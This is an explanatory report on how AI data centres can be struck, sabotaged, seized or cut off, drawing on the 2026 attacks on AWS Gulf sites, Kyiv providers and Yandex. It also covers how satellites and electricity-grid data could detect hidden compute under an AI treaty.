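# Whether Dispersed or Movable AI Data Centres Are Harder to Attack or Seize

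## What an AI data centre is and how it can be lost

An AI data centre is a building, or a cluster of buildings, full of specialised chips used to train and run artificial intelligence models. The largest cost tens of billions of dollars, use as much electricity as a city and are fixed in place. In 2026, data centres became targets in two wars. Iranian drones struck Amazon's data centres in the Gulf in March, and drones also hit a site of the Russian technology company Yandex at Vladimir, according to DCD's *Third strike on Yandex data center in Russia*.

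Armed forces have long protected valuable assets by dividing them up or moving them. In AI, dispersal means spreading compute (the chips and the machines built around them) across sites far enough apart that one attack cannot reach them all. Relocatable compute means machines that their owner can move, whether in containers on land, on vessels at sea or on satellites. Whether either approach makes AI compute harder to destroy or capture depends on what a data centre consists of and what an attacker would have to do to it.

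### How large the sites are

Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of data centres from satellite images and permits, counts a group of buildings as one data centre if they share an owner or operator and are, as a rule of thumb, less than 10 kilometres apart. Such buildings form a campus if they occupy one piece of land and share power, cooling or network links. Epoch AI ranks sites by IT power, the electrical capacity available to the computing equipment alone. At the end of November 2026, the largest was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, at 1,246 megawatts. Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, was second at 1,037 megawatts. For comparison, San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average.

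The ranking of the largest sites changes fast and is uncertain. On 6 November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still ranked New Carlisle first and put Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts, but about a fifth of such estimates are off by more than a factor of 1.4. The growth trend is much clearer. The record for a single site's power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The biggest planned site in the ranking, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

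Companies are concentrating their compute. The 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks have 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, and the five largest account for 4.4 gigawatts, or 28 per cent. This share somewhat overstates the concentration, because the database is incomplete and small sites are the most likely to be missing. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the database covers only 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 per cent. Much compute is already spread out, though nobody planned this as a defence.

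A cluster of 100,000 AI chips needs on the order of 150 megawatts. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars, in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, put the figure about a thousand times too high, at 150,000 megawatts, which is more than nine times the capacity of all 99 sites together. Colossus 1, the predecessor of Colossus 2, had the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in September 2024, by Epoch AI's count. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gives 140 megawatts for the site, which its owner brought into service in 122 days. Newer chips draw more power, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists a first cluster of about 110,000 processors at roughly 210 megawatts. The error could mislead anyone thinking about dispersal, because no location has room for 150,000 megawatts, whereas a company can find room for 150 or 200 in a great many places.

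### What a data centre needs from outside

The chips sit in racks, tall cabinets full of servers. A standard Nvidia rack holds 72 chips and is a little over two metres high. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts its power draw at more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times that of a rack in an ordinary data centre. Most of the site's other unusual features follow from that density. The racks also account for most of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of IT power costs $38 billion, with $26 billion going on servers and network equipment and $12 billion on land, buildings and utility works. An attack that ruined the buildings but spared the racks would destroy about a third of the investment. Burnt chips are harder to replace than walls because the most advanced chip factories are concentrated in Taiwan.

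An AI data centre gets its electricity from the public grid through a substation, from gas turbines near the site, or from both. Transformers and converters lower the voltage in stages. Batteries cover the first moments of an outage, and then diesel generators take over, but only as a short-term reserve. Epoch AI notes that in the United States, a gigawatt-scale set of generators could reach the emissions threshold for major permits after running for a few hours. A government at war could waive the rule, but the generators would still need fuel deliveries.

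Almost all of this electricity turns into heat. A liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to a water circuit, which carries it to equipment outdoors. Some sites evaporate water in cooling towers and so need a steady supply of it; others blow air over refrigerator coils and reuse most of their water. Cooling can take 10 to 20 per cent of a site's power (Song, Kong and colleagues, *From Grid to Chip*, 2026). The equipment that releases the heat has to stand in the open air, which limits how much of a data centre its owner can bury or hide.

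Fibre-optic cables carry requests in and results out. If the cables fail, the machines can go on computing, but nobody outside can use them. A data centre also needs skilled workers. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) counts them alongside chips, electricity, water and data sets as resources that a state must secure and that a rival might try to degrade; a country can train more of them, but slowly and at high cost. People are also a risk, because a gigawatt-scale project brings thousands of construction workers from many firms onto the premises, and vetting them all is difficult.

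### Training, inference and storage

What an owner loses along with a site depends on what the machines were doing.

Training is the long computation that produces a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. For a leading language model, it takes around 10^26 calculations, spread over hundreds of thousands of chips. Anyone who holds the weights can copy them like any other file, so a model survives the destruction of the site if its weights also exist elsewhere. The owner still loses time, because it must wait for other chips and then repeat any part of the run that was not saved. Much of the work that stops will be experiments and the training of models that are never released. At the three developers for which Ostrovsky gives figures, such work took up most of the computing used for research and development, and final training runs took up less than a quarter.

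Inference is the running of a finished model to answer requests. If a site that does this work goes down, users lose the service at once and get it back when other sites with the same weights and enough free chips take over. Sources disagree about how far away those sites can be. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) says that inference is sensitive to delay and that placing it near users has advantages. Epoch AI finds that distance matters little. A signal from Texas takes about 50 milliseconds to reach Tokyo, while a model needs on the order of 10 seconds to write a thousand words. These figures support Epoch AI's view for chatbots and coding tools, so an owner could provide them to a threatened region from well outside it. Self-driving cars and video games tolerate less delay, and some countries require companies to keep data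 within their borders.

Inference has also been easier to house than training. Clancy and Naugle cite 15 to 30 kilowatts per rack for inference and 100 or more for training, so inference could run in less specialised buildings. They add that the gap is closing, because AI agents working through long tasks need almost as much power per rack as training does.

Stored records are lost for good when the disks burn unless there is a copy elsewhere. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* says Ukraine kept its military operations going under Russian missile attack by moving intelligence and targeting data to cloud systems. Dispersal succeeded in this case, but Ukraine was moving data, which did not require finding another hundred megawatts of power.

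### Strike, sabotage, seizure and cut supplies

A strike is an attack from outside the site with weapons such as missiles or drones. Iran's attack on the Amazon facilities is a clear example.

Sabotage is damage by people who get onto the premises or already work there. In the early hours of 18 October 2026, someone tried to set fire to rooms that house equipment for SpaceX's Starlink satellite network, on the grounds of a commercial data centre in Vilnius. The head of Lithuania's crisis management centre linked the attempt to a Russian effort to disrupt Starlink, according to Daily Baltic's *Arson attempt targets SpaceX premises housing Starlink equipment* (2026). The target was communications equipment, not AI chips, but a data centre's owner must guard against the same kind of intruder. Operators seem to take the danger seriously. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure*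 (2026) cites a survey in which 61 per cent of professionals named physical security as a leading threat to American data centres, up from 40 per cent in 2024.

In a seizure, the attacker takes control of the site or its machines instead of destroying them, whether by force or through the law. Vogt and Kollars suggest that Chinese troops invading Taiwan might want to capture the new AI data centres in the south of the island intact. A host government is unlikely to need soldiers, since it may already have the legal power to make a company hand over data or change how it operates. A seizure can harm the owner more than a strike would, because the other side gains what the owner loses, possibly including a copy of the model weights. As for the hardware, Brookings notes that standalone Nvidia H100 and H200 chips are small enough to smuggle, whereas the much larger processors of the American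 firm Cerebras are far harder to steal.

The last form is denial of service by cutting supplies, in which the attacker cuts off what the data centre depends on without touching the data centre itself. On 3 January 2026 arsonists burned a cable bridge in Berlin and left about 45,000 households and more than 2,200 businesses without electricity for several days (Frymark, *Consequences of the Berlin blackout*, 2026). One aim of the group that claimed the attack was to "switch off the digital management of life", Computer Weekly reported. Supplies can also be stopped lawfully, which leaves a data centre in the same position. In April 2026 the public utility in Ypsilanti, Michigan, voted to provide no water to data centres for 12 months while it studied the effects (Michigan Public, *Michigan utility OKs 12-month ban on supplying water for data centers*, 2026).

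These forms overlap. The Berlin fire was sabotage of a power line, and it also cut off power to everyone who depended on that line. A defender has to decide whether to guard the site or its supply lines.

### Four steps for the attacker, five protections for the owner

An attacker has to find the site, reach it, damage or take it, and then keep it out of use for long enough to matter. How hard each step is depends on who the attacker is. An employee bent on sabotage already knows where the site is and can reach it, and so does a government that wants to seize a data centre on its own territory. Arsonists can cut a power line without going near the computers.

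The fourth step is the easiest to forget. The same attack might delay an owner by a week or by several years, depending on what breaks and who holds spares. Berlin had its electricity back within days, but heavy equipment takes far longer to replace. The Foreign Policy Research Institute reports that delivery times for transformers have grown from under a year to more than four. Song and colleagues give 18 to 36 months for building a typical new data centre and 5 to 10 years for the grid work. However, a damaged site may already have its grid connection, and a determined owner with money can build quickly, as Colossus 1 showed when it was built in 122 days. For a seizure, the fourth step means holding the site against whoever wants it back.

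Owners can make these steps harder in several ways, which people often run together.

| Protection | What the owner does | Step it mainly makes harder |
|---|---|---|
| Concealment | Hides where the compute is, or what a building contains | Finding |
| Relocation | Moves the machines themselves | Finding and reaching |
| Hardening | Makes a fixed site withstand attack, by burial, thick concrete or backup systems | Damaging or taking |
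| Dispersal | Spreads compute over sites too far apart for one attack | Damaging or taking all of it |
| Spare capacity | Keeps unused compute elsewhere that can take over the work | Keeping the work stopped |

Relocation is easily confused with concealment. Moving a ship full of chips makes it harder to hit only if the attacker loses track of it, and being movable does not protect a container that stays in the same yard for two years. A campus of eight buildings does not count as dispersed either, because the buildings may share a substation. One event can then stop all eight, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

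Brookings lists reinforced construction, underground halls, drone jamming and air defence as ways to harden a data centre, but warns that all of them are costly and may fail against a sustained swarm of cheap drones or damage to the power supply. Air defence is better treated separately from hardening, under its usual military name of point defence, because it stops a weapon before it arrives and doesn't strengthen the building.

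Cloud companies already keep a good deal of spare capacity. They divide each region into availability zones, groups of one or more data centres built to fail independently of one another. The World Economic Forum (2026) notes in its account of the Gulf strikes that engineers designed this system to handle failed components and outages. A second zone helps if a cooling pump breaks in the first, but much less if an attacker has enough drones to hit both.

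Dispersal limits how much capacity one attack can remove, while spare capacity replaces what is lost. Suppose a company needs 1,000 megawatts of capacity to serve its users. If all of it is on one campus, one successful attack can remove all of it. If it is spread evenly over ten sites, the same attack removes only 100 megawatts, but the company is still 100 megawatts short of what its users need. An idle eleventh site of the same size can make up the shortfall. But if that site shares a power line with the one attacked, cutting the line can disable both.

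## What happened when data centres were attacked in 2026

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had three availability zones in its United Arab Emirates (UAE) region so that customers' work could continue if one failed. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones knocked out two of them.

### Two zones out of three

The drones hit two AWS facilities in the UAE directly, and a blast near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* reports that debris started fires, and that local fire crews shut off both the power and the backup generators while they put the fires out. Water from the fire suppression then caused more damage inside the buildings.

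Losing two zones is much worse than losing one. Suppose a region's customers need 90 megawatts of servers and each of its three zones has 45. If one zone is lost, the remaining 90 megawatts are just enough, but if two are lost, the remaining 45 can run only half the work. Many databases also keep three copies of their records and need two to agree before accepting a change, so they cannot accept changes as normal if only one copy survives.

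About 60 AWS services had trouble, including rented servers, file storage and databases. The ride-hailing and delivery company Careem, the payments firms Hubpay and Alaan, the data company Snowflake and three large UAE banks reported disruption. AWS told customers to start their disaster recovery plans and move their work to regions outside the Middle East.

That last piece of advice mattered because AWS's Bahrain region, though in a different country, lost a zone on the same day. A company that had chosen Bahrain as its fallback for the UAE had two copies several hundred kilometres apart, but both were in the area affected by the war.

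### What AWS could not restore

In April, Iranian drones struck Amazon's sites in Bahrain again, according to *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (Tangermann, 2026). A second zone failed, and the whole region went offline.

On 15 September, AWS set out which customer data was permanently lost (Markovic 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). In the UAE, it gave up on data that customers had stored only in one of the region's three zones, but it was still working on the other two zones and on infrastructure shared across the region. In Bahrain, it gave up on all data that customers had stored only in that region. AWS said the damage there "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ [availability zone] services are designed to withstand".

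A second copy in another zone may still let customers in the UAE recover their data, but it did not help those in Bahrain. Copies in other parts of the world were safe in both cases. Most customers seem to have had such a copy or made one in time. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) quotes AWS as saying that most had resumed operations in other regions "by restoring backups or copying data that remained accessible".

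The second method depended on the pace of the attack. Bahrain's first zone failed on 1 March and its second in April, so customers had some weeks to copy their data out of the zones that still worked. If Iran had disabled both on the same night, only customers who already had backups elsewhere would have kept all their data.

More than six months after the first strikes, AWS was still replacing equipment in the UAE and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. In October, Iran's security chief warned that data centres and undersea cables would be targets if the fighting resumed, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Microsoft, Oracle and Google also run groups of data centres in the region, and the Council's analyst, Connor Martin, argues that none of these companies can reasonably promise customers that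 such attacks will not happen again. The UAE is reportedly reviewing the plans for its own giant AI campus.

### Kyiv in September

The AWS strikes were the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud companies, according to the Uptime Institute, as cited by Tom's Hardware. Kahn (2026) wrote in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that they were believed to be the first deliberate air strikes on data centres. That broader claim contradicts Microsoft's report, noted in CEOBS's *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026), that Ukrainian government data centres were among the first targets of Russian cruise missiles in 2022.

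Russia renewed and intensified its attacks on these targets in 2026. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, dates the increase to mid-September and links it to Russian setbacks on the battlefield, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure* (2026). By the end of that month, strikes had damaged or destroyed about ten data centres in Kyiv, some more than once. The sites belonged to internet providers, web hosting firms and a mobile operator, and at least two were in office buildings. After a drone attack on 23 September, about 100,000 households in and around the capital had internet problems.

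Three accounts of that fortnight describe very different outcomes for the companies: *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (Meduza, 2026), *Kyiv internet providers report major outages after Russian attacks damage data centers* (Antoniuk, 2026) and *Хмарні мішені* (InternetUA, 2026).

| Company | What the strikes did | What happened to the service | Source |
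|---|---|---|---|
| Datagroup | Damaged a data centre in an office building | All services kept running from backup sites, the company said | Meduza |
| Utels | Damaged a site with core network equipment, which lost power | Most customers were back online in about two hours | Antoniuk |
| Pautina | Hit several sites and damaged communications lines | Nearly half the network lost service for a time | Antoniuk |
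| Cosmonova | Hit the same data centre twice | The site shut down and several television channels lost their broadcasts | Meduza, InternetUA |
| MiroHost | Destroyed all its capacity in Ukraine | Nothing in the country was left to run it on | InternetUA |
| Parkovy | Hit the data centre repeatedly | The site had stopped work completely by 1 October | InternetUA |

Datagroup survived the September strike because it had other sites ready to take over. Cosmonova's data centre withstood one hit but failed at the next, which shows that repairing a site doesn't protect it from another attack.

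Even a company with backup sites can run short of them. On 19 October, a ballistic missile destroyed the equipment and infrastructure of a Datagroup data centre, and the company said it could not restore the site, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026). Kyiv had many data centres with different owners, but most of the sites on these lists were in that one city, and Russia could reach all of it night after night.

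### Three Yandex sites in four days

Ukraine answered with strikes on Yandex, which runs Russia's main search engine along with taxi, delivery, payment and email services. Its cloud business had about 64,000 customers in mid-2026. Yandex was in a better position than most of the Kyiv firms. It had six major data centres by Meduza's count (Reuters and The Record say five), spread across several parts of the country. According to a BBC News Russian report cited in Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis*, the company regularly shut down one of the six as a drill and moved its load to the others.

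The first strike went much like the drill. Overnight into 8 October, drones set fire to the data centre at Sasovo, in the Ryazan region, and it shut down. Yandex's connectivity fell to about 70 per cent of normal. Antoniuk (2026), in *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike*, reports that the company moved its work to its other sites, which were running normally, but warned that customers might not be able to rent more capacity. Ukraine went on to attack again, but the first strike alone would have been good evidence for dispersal.

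On 9 October, drones disabled several modules of the data centre at Kaluga. The Insider's *Drones attack two Yandex data centers in two days* (2026) reports that Yandex had called the site its most powerful in Russia, and Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* puts its capacity at 63 megawatts. On 11 October, a third attack shut down the data centre at Vladimir. Yandex Cloud went into emergency mode, which Eldar Murtazin, a Russian technology analyst, took to mean that the company had run out of spare capacity.

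Dispersal made the attack harder, because Ukraine needed three raids to do what one could have done to a single campus. But Ukraine had the resources for three raids, and it flew them faster than Yandex could repair anything. Yandex's customers had about a day between the first attack and the second, compared with weeks for customers in Bahrain.

The effects reached beyond Yandex to banks, shops, news sites, an airport and services that people with diabetes use to monitor their blood sugar. Users of Yandex's payment service could not access their money. Orders for taxis and food also failed in three Central Asian countries (Uzbekistan, Kyrgyzstan and Kazakhstan), and there were reports of similar trouble in Serbia, Armenia and Belarus. According to Meduza, the disruption was this wide because too much of the Russian data storage market depends on one company. Yandex had spread its machines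 over six sites, but many of its customers kept everything with Yandex.

### How Yandex recovered

Yandex restored consumer services first. On the day of the third strike, it said it was restoring access to search, maps, taxis and mail, though some functions were still missing, according to Xinhua's *Russian IT giant Yandex resuming services following Ukrainian drone attacks* (2026). Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» после атак на дата-центры восстановил ключевые функции всех сервисов* (2026) reported that the key functions of all Yandex services were working by 29 October.

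Replacing the hardware will take much longer. An industry source told the newspaper Kommersant that deliveries could take up to six months, and others in the market thought it nearly impossible to get large numbers of servers before the end of 2026, according to The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026). If that is right, Yandex restored its main services within three weeks mostly on machines the drones had missed, which is the strongest evidence from these strikes for spreading compute out. Yandex also arranged for its rivals VK Cloud, Selectel and K2Cloud to take in affected customers quickly. Most of these firms' sites are in Moscow and St Petersburg, so many customers who moved were still hosted in a country under attack.

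Whether data survived depended on how many copies there were. Meduza's *Ukraine hit a data center operated by the Russian tech giant Yandex* explains that Yandex keeps files that customers upload to its cloud storage in several data centres at once. Customers who rent virtual machines (simulated computers that run on Yandex's servers) have to back them up themselves, and Yandex sells a service for this. On 10 November the company said it had restored 97.16 per cent of cloud customers' data. It could not recover the rest because the equipment was too badly damaged and those customers had no backups on the platform, Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) reports. According to The Moscow Times' *Nearly 3% of Cloud Customer Data Permanently Lost After Drone Strikes* (2026), Yandex said that customers who had switched on automatic backups lost nothing. Vedomosti's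 *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026) reported that by early December the company had restored access to 99.99 per cent of files on Yandex Disk, its file storage service for the public.

All of these figures come from Yandex, which has a strong incentive to make its recovery look good. But Yandex is unlikely to have made up its admission that it permanently lost customers' data.

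Meduza suggests that Yandex could now divide its compute further, just as the online retailer Wildberries decided to spread its stock over smaller warehouses after Ukrainian strikes on its large ones. Yandex's six sites, with enough spare capacity to lose one, were too few for this war. More sites would help only if Yandex also kept more capacity idle, which is expensive when servers are scarce.

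### The AI machines

Yandex's AI hardware was much more concentrated than its cloud. The company trained its models on three supercomputers with a combined capacity of 50.36 petaflops (about 50 million billion calculations per second), and all three were in data centres that Ukraine hit. Two of the supercomputers, Lyapunov and Chervonenkis, were at Sasovo.

It is not known whether the drones damaged any of the three supercomputers. Yandex had not said by mid-October, according to *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, a Reuters report carried by KSL. Yandex could restore a customer's files from a copy, but it would have to replace damaged supercomputer hardware, which would be hard. The machines ran on Nvidia A100 chips, a 2020 model that is old by the standards of leading AI companies but still difficult for Russia to buy because of Western sanctions.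 Mikhail Klimarev, a Russian internet expert, told Reuters that such equipment does reach the country, but at a high price and by indirect routes, from sellers willing to risk being sanctioned.

On 14 October, drones attacked a data centre at Balakovo that belongs to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank and Yandex's main domestic rival in AI. Reuters calls it the country's biggest data centre, but Tom's Hardware says Yandex's Kaluga site is the biggest. Sberbank confirmed the attack and said that all its systems were working normally. This may be because the site was doing little for customers. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, it was still under construction, and the supercomputer that Russian state media expected there was not due to start operating until 2027. Sberbank's most advanced working supercomputer is in Moscow. Some Russian commentators concluded instead that Sberbank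 protects its sites better than Yandex does.

The Council expects the strikes to set Russian AI back but barely affect the global race, because Russia is so far behind. Sberbank estimates that Russia trails the leading American and Chinese developers by up to nine months, while a university aligned with the Kremlin estimates three to five years.

### What the attackers said

Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed that they targeted the Bahrain site because AWS runs work for the US military there. AWS declined to comment, and Kahn found no evidence either way on whether the strikes had affected American military computing. An Air Force contractor quoted by Tom's Hardware said that more sensitive government work stays in facilities reserved for the United States, but that the strikes might have affected contractors' data. Bahrain was the only one of the three sites that the drones did not hit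 directly on 1 March. That casts some doubt on Iran's claim but doesn't disprove it, since drones can miss their targets.

Russia's defence ministry described its strikes on Ukrainian data centres as a "forced digital detox". Russian sources also said that a strike on 17 September hit a data centre of the Ukrainian cloud company De Novo, which had suffered damage from an indirect hit in July. De Novo did not confirm the September hit, so it is not in the table above.

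Ukraine's government called the attacks on Yandex a response to the Russian attacks. Reuters wrote that they appeared to be aimed at Russia's ambitions in AI. Both could be true, but the choice of sites doesn't prove that AI was a motive, because someone who only wanted to disrupt daily life in Russia would also have picked Yandex's large data centres.

Russia uses automated accounts, or bots, to spread propaganda online. Cybersecurity experts said that Russian bot traffic had fallen to 49 per cent of its usual level after the strikes, and President Volodymyr Zelensky said there was less hatred on social media as a result, according to Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations notes that others soon disputed this. Even a real fall in traffic would prove little about propaganda, because companies run all kinds of harmless automated programs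 on rented servers, and these would have stopped too.

### Why frontier AI sites may differ

A conservative count is 27 attacks on data centres by 17 October 2026, according to CEOBS. This sample is small, and the well-documented cases are skewed towards attacks with serious effects, such as disrupting a country's taxis, because an attack that only breaks a few windows may never be reported. The record therefore probably makes data centres look somewhat more fragile than they are.

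The struck sites were also small by the standards of frontier AI. Kaluga's 63 megawatts are about a twentieth of the capacity of Colossus 2. Most of the documented harm was to ordinary cloud work such as payments, websites and stored files, which is easy to divide and move. A bank that loses its servers in the UAE can rent some in Europe within hours if it has a backup. An AI company that lost a gigawatt would need to find more computing capacity than almost any other site has, in a market already short of it. Justin Copie, the head of an AWS partner company, told Haranas that people do not realise how scarce compute is.

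Data loss was the most lasting harm to AWS's and Yandex's customers. An AI developer with copies of its model weights elsewhere would mainly lose computing time, and these cases provide almost no evidence about that kind of loss. No operator has described what happened to a training run that a strike interrupted. Yandex's three supercomputers are the most likely to have been running one, but the company has said less about them than about its other machines.

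Every site in these accounts was a fixed building that the attackers easily found, so the wars provide no evidence about movable data centres.

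## Whether data centres can be hidden

Most companies do not hide their data centres, and Google publishes a directory of its own. But the exact location of Stargate UAE, OpenAI's one-gigawatt project in Abu Dhabi, was not public. On 3 April 2026, Brigadier General Ebrahim Zolfaghari of Iran's Revolutionary Guards published a video threatening the site, according to Small Wars Journal's *Iran’s Stargate Threat* (2026). The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026) describes the video as opening on a blurred satellite view of the desert, then switching to sharp night-vision footage. A map marked the construction site, with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". Two sources told Reuters that the map was correct, in a report published by The Straits Times as *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

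It is not clear how Iran found the site. It may have had an informant, or it may have seen the site in satellite pictures, where the construction of a gigawatt data centre is hard to overlook. Either way, Iran found the site before it opened, even though the address had been kept out of the news.

### What gives a large site away

To recognise an AI data centre in satellite images, Epoch AI looks for cooling units around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators along its sides, and a substation nearby. A warehouse can be just as big, but it has only trucks and loading areas around it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Power lines are another sign, and public satellite images already show those that feed aluminium smelters, which need about as much electricity as a large data centre, according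 to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty. A working data centre may also stay at nearly the same temperature all day because its chips run and need cooling around the clock, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests looking for this with infrared satellites.

A data centre is most visible during construction. At Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, a satellite image from May 2024 shows cleared ground and fenced construction yards five months before the developer, Khazna, announced its data centre there. In April 2025, Khazna said the steel structures were complete, but images from that month show that the builders had not finished the foundations. The Federation of American Scientists warns that satellite images are much better for following a known project than for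 finding an unknown one. Searchers usually need a hint about where to look. Epoch AI, for example, had read that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, so it searched the county for freshly cleared land and compared the new buildings with an Amazon site in Indiana.

Public records often give clues to a data centre's location. American data centres normally need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application may include the address, owner, number of generators and even blueprints. In Memphis, the local utility published a satellite picture marking two of the substations that supply Colossus 1.

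Smaller sites are harder to spot. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100 chips. A site of that size fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling equipment, and few ordinary buildings that small have a cooling tower. At one megawatt, the cooling units look like those of a hotel or supermarket.

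The 10-megawatt figure rests on a single small study of a computer program that found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed the four below it. Four misses are too few to establish a threshold, and intelligence agencies may do better than open researchers. The figure also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think a site at the top of that range, about as large as Colossus 1 was in September 2024, would be difficult to hide. Even an underwater data centre would be easier to detect during construction than afterwards, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026).

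Even when a data centre is visible, satellite images are unlikely to show whether it is used for AI, and Epoch AI often cannot tell which company is using a site. This uncertainty gives some protection against an attacker who wants to stop one developer's work, but not against one willing to hit any large data centre.

### What electricity meters show

Electricity data can reveal sites far too small for satellites to detect. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, imagines a treaty that limits AI training and a developer who breaks it by dividing a training run among many "islands". An island is a group of chips at one site that trains its own copy of the model and occasionally exchanges updates with the other sites. The smallest island in the study has 16 H100 chips, the most the draft treaty would let anyone keep unregistered.

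Although such an island is small for a data centre, it uses too much electricity to pass for a home. Each of its 16 chips, with its share of the server, draws about one kilowatt. Cooling adds roughly 60 per cent, for a total of about 26 kilowatts. The average American household uses 1.2 kilowatts, so the island uses as much as about 20 homes.

Judged by its average demand alone, an island that draws 26 kilowatts could pass for a business, since about 943,000 American commercial buildings average more than 25 kilowatts. Its steady demand distinguishes it. Steadiness is measured by the load factor, which is average demand divided by peak demand. A shop that averages 26 kilowatts and peaks at 52 has a load factor of 0.5, which is typical of a business that closes at night. The island draws the same power day and night, so its load factor is close to 1.

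Few ordinary buildings come near that. Of 796 buildings with measured demand of 50 kilowatts or more, only six had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. If the same share held for the roughly 490,000 American commercial buildings with that much demand, inspectors would have about 3,700 to check. The sample is not ideal because it consists mostly of university and public buildings. All of them also use more power than a 16-chip island.

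An island is harder to find when it sits behind the meter of a larger customer, such as a factory, whose own demand hides it. Grid data cannot identify it directly, so someone has to inspect the site. Parshall assumes that an island would attract notice if it used more than a fifth of its host's electricity. On that assumption, about 235,000 American sites could host a 16-chip island without attracting notice.

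Inspectors do not have to visit every possible host to find an island. A training run of 10^26 calculations, about what a leading language model needs, would take 131 such islands two years. If inspectors visited just under 2.3 per cent of the possible hosts in that time, chosen at random, each island would have a nearly 98 per cent chance of escaping a visit, but the chance that all 131 escaped would be only about 5 per cent. This would take about 5,300 visits, or some 2,650 a year. The table gives Parshall's estimates for other cases, all for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one island within two years.

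| Calculations in the training run | 16-chip islands | 128-chip islands | 2,048-chip islands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 13 islands; 24,112 inspections a year | 2 islands; 8,239 a year | 1 island; 329 a year |
| 10^26 | 131 islands; 2,649 a year | 18 islands; 1,627 a year | 1 island; 329 a year |
| 10^27 | 1,313 islands; 267 a year | 174 islands; 181 a year | 12 islands; 77 a year |

For comparison, the American workplace safety agency OSHA carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. The larger the secret run, the fewer inspections it takes to find part of it, because there are more islands to find. Bigger islands are also easier to find, because few customers use enough power to mask them.

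These numbers are optimistic. They depend on inspectors knowing how big the islands are. If they do not, the figure for a run of 10^26 calculations rises from 2,649 inspections a year to 6,748. The numbers also depend on inspectors always finding the chips when they visit the right building, and on grid data revealing every island that uses more than a fifth of its host's power. When Parshall tried a simple check of monthly consumption on 804 real meters, it missed 17 to 26 per cent of such islands. If inspectors also overlooked half the islands they visited, they would need about four times as many inspections. For a run of 10^26 calculations and islands of known size, that would be about 10,600 a year, which is still manageable.

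More sophisticated detection methods are not ready for use across a whole country. Training draws power in regular pulses, which a detector can often pick out on a single power line. But roughly 200,000 lines distribute power to American neighbourhoods, so one false alarm per line per day would add up to about six million a month.

A treaty inspector also has an easier task than an attacker, because finding one island is enough to expose the whole violation. An attacker that finds and destroys one of 131 islands removes less than one per cent of the chips. But islands this small hold so little compute that it would take nearly 80,000 of them to match the IT power of Colossus 2.

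### The British Columbia precedent

Utilities already search for hidden loads of about this size. To help police find possible cannabis growers, Sacramento's utility gave them lists of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts, about a seventh of what a 16-chip island uses.

The closest precedent is in British Columbia, where cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s, equal to 1.6 per cent of the utility BC Hydro's sales. Parshall estimates that there were about 4,000 sites, each drawing 20 to 40 kilowatts. BC Hydro installed smart meters and later compared the power entering each local line with the total on its customers' meters. If a line takes in 1,000 kilowatts, the meters record 930 and the wires should lose about 40, then about 30 kilowatts are missing, and field crews can look for the source. BC Hydro says its smart meter programme cut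 theft by more than 80 per cent.

The case shows that a utility can find thousands of scattered small loads if it has a financial reason to look. It is weaker evidence that secret AI chips could be found. Theft had been falling since 2012, and BC Hydro began comparing whole lines only around 2015, so most of the fall must have other causes. The number of sites is also uncertain, and could be as low as 1,200 if fans and cooling used as much power as they do in American cannabis farms. Above all, the comparison finds only unpaid electricity use. If the operator of an AI island paid its bill, the utility would have no reason to investigate unless a regulator told it to.

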